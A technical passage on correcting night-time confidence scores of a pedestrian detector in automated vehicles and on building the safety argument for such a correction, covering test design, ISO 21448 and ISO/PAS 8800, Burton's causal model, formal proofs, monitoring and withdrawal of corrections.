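All of these averages can improve while the system misses more of the people it most needs to detect, such as those in the car's path. Suppose a detector gives 1,000 night boxes a raw score of 0.20, and 86 of them contain a person. The offset map from the running example corrects the score to 0.086. Of the 200 boxes in the car's path, 40 (20%) contain a person, compared with 46 (about 6%) of the other 800. The system keeps boxes that score above 0.091 and counts one miss as equal to ten false alarms.

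| | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.20 | 0.086 |
| Average calibration gap | 11.4 points | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.092 | 0.079 |
| Total cost, in false alarms | 914 | 860 |
| Real people discarded in the car's path | 0 | 40 |

The correction improves calibration, the Brier score and even the total penalty for errors, because it removes 914 false alarms and adds only 86 misses. But the raw score happened to be right for the 200 boxes in the car's path, which the system now discards although 40 of them are people. Keeping those boxes would add 160 false alarms and prevent 40 misses. The system could keep them by using a separate correction for boxes in its path, but engineers would find the problem only by counting misses there. They should choose such safety-relevant counts before the test, for example missed people within stopping distance, and report them separately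 from the overall miss rate.

### The tests a correction should pass

| Test | Result that counts against the correction |
|---|---|
| Uncorrected scores with a well-chosen threshold | The correction is no better |
| One correction shared by all conditions | Separate corrections are no better |
| Drives from another place | The improvement disappears |
| Groups that the correction was not meant to change | Misses, false alarms or calibration errors increase |
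| Recorded operation without control of the vehicle | Decisions get worse in situations absent from the test set |

The uncorrected baseline needs to be tuned as carefully as the new method. With its default settings, the detector used by Zhou and Jia found 5,684 of 7,246 people in the 319 test images. Choosing a better threshold and merging overlapping boxes differently raised this to 5,848, and the trained re-scoring model raised it to 6,004. The model therefore found 320 more people than the default settings did, but the simpler changes could achieve about half of that gain. Comparing condition-specific maps with one shared correction likewise shows how much of their gain a simpler method could achieve.

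Results can differ on data from another place. Zhou and Jia applied their model, unchanged, to 256 images from a different photograph collection. It detected 933 people, compared with 934 for the tuned baseline and 942 for the default detector, and produced the most unmatched boxes. It did better on street video, detecting 3,030 people against 2,994 for a baseline with the same overlap rule. But the 223 frames came from only seven sequences, and without two of them, the model would have trailed a rival re-scoring method instead of leading it. To avoid overstating such evidence, Poh and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling whole drives instead of scenes.

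A correction for night can harm other groups if the vehicle mistakes dusk for night, or if engineers change a shared threshold at the same time. Totals can hide this harm. The re-scoring model found 300 people that the tuned baseline had missed, but it missed 144 that the baseline had found, so the total shows only a gain of 156. Engineers should compare the two systems person by person and check whether the losses cluster in one group.

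Engineers also need to decide in advance how much harm they would accept. If they check 20 unaffected groups at the usual 5% level, there is a 64% chance of at least one false warning, assuming the tests are independent. Stricter intervals reduce that risk, but a non-significant result doesn't prove that nothing got worse. Suppose a group contains 1,000 people, and the corrected system detects ten people the original missed but misses ten the original detected. The change in the miss rate is 0, with a 95% margin of about 0.9 percentage points, so engineers can rule out an increase of one point. If both numbers are 30 instead, the margin is 1.5 points and they can't rule out that increase.

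In the last test, engineers run the old and corrected versions in shadow mode on the same images. To save labelling effort, they can examine only the boxes that one version keeps and the other discards. Where the versions agree, they make the same errors, so the disagreements are enough to estimate the difference in misses and false alarms, but not the total number of misses. Engineers can also use the corrected scores to estimate the number of false alarms without labels. Taylor and colleagues add up 1 − p over all kept boxes, where p is the estimated probability that a box is real. If annotators find many more false alarms in a sample than this method predicts, the correction no longer fits the conditions on the road.

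Recordings cannot show how a corrected score would change the rest of a drive, no matter how many are collected. If the correction makes a vehicle brake earlier, its sensors will capture different images a second later, but the recordings contain only the images that followed the original decision. Engineers need simulation or supervised driving on a closed track to test these effects.

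## Arguing that a corrected system is safe

To show that a vehicle is safe to drive at night, the manufacturer needs good test results and an explanation of why they are enough. An assurance case sets out that explanation as a structured argument. It starts from a claim about the whole system, such as "the vehicle is acceptably safe at night on these streets", breaks it into smaller claims, and supports each with evidence. A correction responds to a known weakness but also adds parts that can fail, and the argument has to cover both.

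### What the standards cover

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually cited as ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise without any fault in the vehicle. A detector that performs poorly in the dark has a performance insufficiency, and darkness is the triggering condition that exposes it. ISO 26262 covers software and hardware faults. A correction for night can involve both standards. A correction map that does not suit new drives is a performance insufficiency, while a programming error that applies the daytime map at night is a fault.

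The 2022 edition is still current and has chapters on the decision to release a system and on observing it in operation. A revision began in October 2025, according to *Road vehicles*, a project page of the German standards body DIN. By July 2026, ISO had started to study a working draft.

A companion document, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), describes properties of AI systems that engineers can use in a safety argument. It concentrates on machine learning but does not cover specific methods such as deep neural networks. ISO's abstract for the draft mentioned architectural measures for controlling failures, which could include post-processing. ISO marked the document for revision in February 2026 and plans to replace it with a series that has separate parts for vocabulary and general requirements. DIN records that work on two supporting technical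 reports, *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* and *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, began in June 2026.

The scope statements of ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 do not mention recalibration, so engineers cannot justify a corrected score just by citing them. Many build the argument using the University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), which divides the work into six stages and supplies templates for the safety argument. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) notes that, under AMLAS, safety claims about a learned component are meaningful only within a particular system and setting. A night-time correction that is safe in a slow delivery robot may therefore need a new argument in a car.

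### Burton's causal model

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) traces a failure through a chain of events. A cause, such as too few night images in the training data, leaves a weakness in the network. A triggering condition, such as an unlit road, exposes the weakness and produces a wrong output. If post-processing does not compensate for it, the system may act unsafely. Engineers can break the chain early by improving the data or the network, or late by catching wrong outputs while the vehicle is driving.

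For each class of error k, Burton sets two conditions:

Eₖ ≥ VTₖ and OTₖ ≥ DCₖ

Eₖ is a measured property of the network, such as its recall at night, and VTₖ is the target for it. OTₖ is the share of errors in the class that run-time measures catch, and DCₖ, the required diagnostic coverage, is the share they need to catch. If Eₖ meets VTₖ and OTₖ meets DCₖ for every class, engineers infer that the whole system fails rarely enough. This inference is inductive and not a proof, and Burton describes the aim as making the "leap of faith" as small as possible.

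Coverage should be measured separately for each class because an average can hide a class that has no coverage. In a hypothetical example, a detector makes 20 dangerous errors in 1,000 night encounters with pedestrians, and engineers respond by correcting its confidence scores and lowering the threshold.

| Error | Before | Caught | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's box scored below the old threshold | 10 | 9 | 1 |
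| Person has no box | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Person's box has the wrong class | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Overall coverage is 45%, but it is 90% for the first class and zero for the others. No further improvement to the scores or the threshold can meet a limit of two dangerous errors per 1,000 encounters. Engineers should also credit the correction only with the errors it catches beyond those that the best threshold on the raw scores would catch.

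Burton's table for a pedestrian detector lists unreliable confidence values as a source of incorrect classification. It gives temperature scaling as the remedy at design time and no measure at run time. That suits a single calibration map that engineers fit once and use in all conditions. Engineers also fit a map for night at design time, but the vehicle has to decide when to apply it. The safety argument therefore needs evidence about both the map and the vehicle's decision to use it.

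The table measures temperature scaling by the remaining accuracy rate, which is the share of outputs that pass a confidence threshold and are right, and the remaining error rate, which is the share that pass and are wrong. In the day and night example, correcting the night scores while keeping the threshold at 0.7 cuts the remaining error rate from 40% to zero, but only because the system no longer keeps any night boxes. The remaining accuracy rate therefore also falls, from 60% to zero.

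Aravantinos and Schlicht, in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*, would simplify the task by treating a confidence score purely as a fault detector. Engineers would list the dangerous faults, choose a threshold for each, and count how many faults the score detects on a test set, without having to establish what a score of 0.6 means. This works well if the system only compares the score with a threshold, but it is not enough if a tracker multiplies scores from successive frames or a planner weighs them against the downsides of braking, because those calculations are right only if the scores are probabilities.

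### A correction with a proof

Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021), in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, built a formal argument for a correction that enlarges boxes instead of changing scores. They first argued that intersection over union (IoU) is a poor measure of safety. If a pedestrian fills a box of 40 by 100 pixels, a predicted box of 36 by 100 inside it has an IoU of 0.9 but leaves part of the person outside. A box of 80 by 100 around the whole person has an IoU of 0.5. If the vehicle treats everything outside the predicted boxes as free road and keeps no extra distance, the second box is safer.

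Cheng and colleagues therefore call a detection safe if the predicted box contains the whole person. For each predicted box in the training data that does not, the software calculates how much wider and taller the box would have to be. In their example, the largest factors are 1.9 for width and 1.2 for height, so on the road the post-processor enlarges every box by those factors. The claim is that the enlarged boxes always cover the pedestrians wherever the vehicle is meant to operate.

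Cheng and colleagues first based the argument on two premises, that the training data faithfully represent operation and that the enlarged boxes cover every labelled pedestrian in the training data. When they translated these into logic and tried to derive the claim with a theorem prover, the derivation failed. It succeeded only after they added the premise that each label contains the whole person and the rule that if A covers B and B covers C, then A covers C.

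A method that combines confidence in separate claims into one number could assign 100% confidence to a conclusion if confidence in the original two premises were 100%, even though the conclusion did not follow from them. Cheng and colleagues therefore treat the combined figure as an upper bound.

The proof's premise about the training data requires the network to behave in operation exactly as it did in training, which Cheng and colleagues themselves call extremely strong. A weaker, more realistic premise is that n fresh boxes are exchangeable with new ones. If the width factor is the largest that any of the n boxes needs, the chance that a new box needs a larger one is at most 1/(n + 1). With 999 boxes, that chance is at most 0.1% for width and 0.1% for height, so the chance that either factor is too small is at most 0.2%. But the bound is an average over conditions, and enlarging boxes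 does not protect a pedestrian the network fails to detect. Each enlarged box also has 2.28 times its original area, so the vehicle's path will appear blocked more often.

A similar proof is available for one part of a recalibration argument. Let g be the map for a condition, t the old threshold on raw scores and t′ the new threshold on corrected scores. If g never decreases and

g(t) ≥ t′ for every condition,

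then the system keeps every box that it kept before, because a raw score of at least t gives a corrected score of at least g(t). In the running example, the offset maps turn the old threshold of 0.7 into 0.47 at night and 0.77 by day, both above the new threshold of 0.091. The new threshold therefore cannot discard a person whom the old one kept, even if the vehicle mistakes night for day. Had the old threshold been 0.20, the night map would have turned it into 0.086 and the proof would have failed. That is how the correction in the earlier test example came to discard 40 people in the car's path.

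No such proof can show that the corrected scores are right, because calibration is a claim about frequencies, which a single box cannot confirm or refute.

### The argument for one night correction

The safety argument must show that detection errors at night lead to dangerous encounters with pedestrians at no more than a stated rate. A first version might rest on four supporting claims.

| Supporting claim | Typical evidence | What would undermine it |
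|---|---|---|
| The vehicle recognises night | Comparison with labelled drives | Recognition fails where the detector is weakest |
| The night map is valid | Calibration on separate drives | Test nights differ from nights in service |
| Other software uses the score as intended | Review of every module that reads it | A module still expects raw scores |
| Nothing else gets worse | Tests in all conditions | More false braking, slower processing |

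Recognition and detection can fail in the same frames, so a system that recognises 99% of night frames may correct a smaller share of the dangerous errors. If the other 1% of frames contain 10% of those errors, the correction reaches at most 90% of them, and diagnostic coverage depends on that figure. The evidence therefore has to include the number of dangerous errors in wrongly recognised frames, as well as the number of such frames.

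The claim that the map is valid rests on test data. *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, by Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, lists what engineers must show before such data can support a claim about performance. The test set must be able to reveal the relevant faults and must represent the conditions of use. The measured quantity must relate to the performance that matters, and the result must hold beyond the images tested. A low calibration error on 50 night drives could fail every one of these requirements if all the drives were on lit streets and the calibration error has little to do with missed pedestrians.

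Burton and colleagues demonstrate the problem with partly hidden pedestrians. They trained a small network on street images, then covered the lower half of each detected person in 383 test images. The ten internal feature maps they examined were active for the lower body in 80% to 85% of cases when it was visible, but in only 5% to 25% when it was covered. These parts of the network had therefore learned to respond to legs, which counting missed people would not have revealed. Engineers who found such a detector weak at night might fit a correction for darkness when it actually fails because legs are hard to see against dark tarmac. The correction would then be wrong on a dark road with light-coloured paving.

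A confidence interval does not cover this kind of doubt. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* uses a scale on which the lower levels concern random variation and statistical confidence, and the higher levels concern whether the evidence is complete and whether engineers understand the structure behind it. A large sample can show that 60% of the boxes were correct to within five points. It is harder to establish whether the test included enough kinds of night, and harder still to establish whether "night" is the right group at all. Collecting more boxes from the same drives would not settle either question.

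Engineers can check how other software uses the score by reading its code, but they have to find all the software that uses it. Suppose a tracker written by another team starts a new track only when a score reaches 0.7. At night, the offset map lowers a raw score of 0.86 to 0.7, so the tracker no longer starts tracks for people with raw scores between 0.7 and 0.86. The earlier proof about the threshold does not cover this case, because the tracker applies its own threshold later.

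The meaning of the score can also change between modules. A box slightly beside a distant pedestrian may count as false under the map's matching rule, but the planner should still slow down for it. A written contract between the modules helps expose such differences. Burton recommends contracts that state what a component guarantees and assumes. Here the contract should state the matching rule, the classes, the conditions and the smallest box for which the score is valid.

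To support the claim that nothing else gets worse, engineers have to test the whole vehicle as well as check the detector's results in daylight. A lower night threshold can send many more boxes to the tracker, which needs more time to compare them with existing tracks. If the delay grows by a tenth of a second, a car at 50 km/h travels another 1.4 metres before it responds. False alarms can also make the vehicle brake in front of following traffic.

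Even if all four claims are true, the main claim does not follow, because a vehicle can hit a pedestrian for whom the detector drew no box, however accurate the scores are. Like the first version by Cheng and colleagues, the argument lacks a premise. It needs a fifth claim, that other measures deal with the errors that no score can correct, and this may well be the hardest one to support.

Some reviewers will want a confidence figure for the whole argument. If they are 95% sure of each of the five claims, the chance that at least one is false is at most five times 5%, or 25%, however the doubts are related. They can therefore be at least 75% sure that all five hold. The 75% applies to the main claim only if the five claims together imply it. The 95% is usually a judgement rather than a measurement, so the calculation is more useful for finding the weakest claim than for deciding whether to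 release the system.

### What a correction can hide or break

Aravantinos and Schlicht raise the most serious objection to correcting for a known weakness instead of removing it. Conventional software fails the same way whenever it receives the same input, and they see no acceptable reason to leave a reproducible failure unfixed. A detector known to be wrong on 40% of certain night boxes appears to have such a failure.

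A network may detect a pedestrian in one image and miss the same person after a slight shift, and engineers cannot trace the difference to a faulty line of code. In this respect its errors resemble random hardware failures, for which safety engineers routinely use run-time detection. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* also accepts architectural measures against known weaknesses, because most realistic networks will keep some, provided that engineers evaluate how many errors the measures stop. This justifies a correction for errors that remain after a serious attempt to fix the network, but the justification is weak if training on a few thousand more night images would have removed them.

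A correction can also make the weakness disappear from reports. Once the night map works, the calibration error at night is close to zero, but the detector still misses as many people and mistakes as many shadows for people as before. A manager who sees only the calibration error may cancel the collection of more night images. Engineers can prevent this by continuing to report the uncorrected detector's recall and precision for each condition, and by keeping the weakness on the list of open problems.

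Retraining creates the opposite danger, because an old correction can make an improved network's scores wrong. If new training data raise the share of night boxes scored 0.8 that are correct from 60% to 80%, the raw scores are now right. The old map still lowers them to 0.6, so a planner that brakes hard only above 0.7 would not brake hard for these boxes. A new camera can have the same effect without any change to the network. Willers and colleagues point out that the position and angle of a sensor vary between vehicle models and within manufacturing tolerances, so one map may not suit an entire fleet.

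Evidence becomes circular when it depends on the system it is meant to test. Labelling is expensive, so engineers may use a second network to decide which night boxes are correct. If both networks learned from the same images, they may share mistakes. If the second network accepts 30 of the 80 false boxes in the running example, the measured share of correct boxes rises from 60% to 75%, and a map fitted to these labels gives 0.75. A test with labels from the same network would then wrongly show that the map is perfectly calibrated. Human labels for a random sample of the boxes would avoid this circularity, especially if the annotators cannot see the detector's output.

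Switching between maps adds faults of its own. The light sensor can stick, an update can swap two sets of constants, or the condition signal can arrive after the frame it applies to. Engineers can test for these faults by sending wrong, late and missing signals and checking that the vehicle changes to a default they have already approved.

Despite these risks, a correction is unusually easy to inspect. A logistic map has two constants, and a reviewer can calculate its output for any score by hand. With four conditions and scores rounded to three decimal places, a program can check all 4,004 possible combinations, but it cannot check every image that a network might receive. Engineers can also deploy a correction without retraining the network, and they can easily explain its effect on each box after an accident.

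### Comparison with other remedies

| Remedy | Effect on people without a box | Main evidence needed | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the scores | None | Labelled boxes from the condition | The weakness remains |
| Retrain the network | May give them a box | New tests in every condition | Can introduce new errors |
| Add a sensor | May detect them | Recordings from both sensors together | Cost, new ways to fail |
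| Drive more slowly | More time to detect and stop | Detection and stopping distances | Longer journeys, traffic behind |
| Bar operation | Removes the vehicle from the condition | Recognition before and during a journey | Loss of service |

Of the remedies in the table, only retraining can remove the weakness itself, but it can also change the output for every image. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* therefore requires updates to improve safety without an unacceptable loss elsewhere. For example, a network retrained for better recall at night might be worse at detecting children by day. Retraining also invalidates every map fitted to the old network, so engineers usually have to calibrate again.

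Burton suggests comparing camera results with other sensor data to find missed pedestrians. This catches errors that recalibration cannot, as long as the sensors do not fail together, but it takes the longest to introduce in vehicles already on the road because each one needs the hardware fitted.

Driving more slowly helps even when engineers do not know why the detector fails. With a half-second delay and braking at 7 m/s², a car needs about 21 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 9 metres from 30 km/h. If the detector first finds a person in dark clothes at 15 metres, the slower car stops in time, but the faster one hits the person at about 32 km/h. Burton treats lower speed in certain weather as a measure outside the learned component that allows the network to meet less demanding requirements. The vehicle still has to recognise the weather, and no practical speed protects a person it never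 detects.

The safety argument is simplest when the vehicle is barred from operating in conditions where its classifier is weak, and such a ban can have a large effect. If a fifth of all driving is at night and dangerous errors are ten times as frequent then, night accounts for 71% of them. An operator can enforce a ban on night driving with a clock and a map. A ban on fog is less dependable, because fog can form during a journey and the vehicle must then detect it and reach a safe place to stop. People who would have used the vehicle will travel some other way, which may be more or less dangerous.

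The remedies work well together when each covers errors that the others miss. A manufacturer could lower the speed limit at night immediately, correct the confidence scores a few weeks later, and raise the limit again only after retraining. It should not count the same benefit twice, though. If the argument for a higher speed relies on a second sensor to find people the detector misses, the vehicle has to return to the lower speed when that sensor fails.

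### Changing and withdrawing a correction

A map is valid only for the software and hardware that produced its calibration data. Engineers should therefore give one version number to the combination of the network, the suppression settings, the camera and its image processing, the condition recogniser, the maps and the thresholds. When the vehicle starts, its software can compare these versions and reject a map that belongs to another network. The record should also identify the calibration drives and the matching rule so that others can repeat the fit.

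The maps and thresholds have to change together, including when engineers restore an earlier version. If an update removes the night map but leaves the threshold at 0.091, the system applies a threshold meant for corrected scores to raw ones.

Engineers then monitor the system to check whether the argument still holds. Suppose annotators label 400 randomly chosen night boxes each week, all from different encounters and all with a corrected score of 0.60. About 240 should be correct, with a standard deviation of 9.8. An alarm set to sound at 210 or fewer would sound falsely about once in 770 weeks. If the true share fell to 50%, the alarm would have about an 85% chance of sounding in the first week. With 50 groups, there would be three or four false alarms a year, so engineers need a second sample before they conclude that the map is wrong. They also need to label whole images from time to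 time, because a sample of boxes cannot reveal people the detector left unboxed.

Engineers should set the grounds for action before release, when there is no pressure to keep vehicles running.

| Finding | Immediate response |
|---|---|
| Network, camera or suppression settings change | Block the old map until engineers refit and retest it |
| Corrected scores drift beyond the stated margin | Restrict speed in the condition and collect new labels |
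| The vehicle often fails to recognise the condition | Use the approved default or stop operating there |
| An accident contradicts a claim in the argument | Suspend operation in the condition and review the claim |
| A new network no longer has the weakness | Remove the correction after testing without it |

*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* describes the same principle for the whole system. Evidence from operation can invalidate an assumption, and the operator may then have to restrict the system or remove it from service until engineers build a new argument. Favorable evidence can justify fewer restrictions, but only after engineers repeat the assurance process.

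Withdrawing a correction can be unsafe because it brings back the weakness that made the correction necessary. If the planned fallback is a lower speed or a ban on night driving, it has to take effect in the same update that removes the correction.
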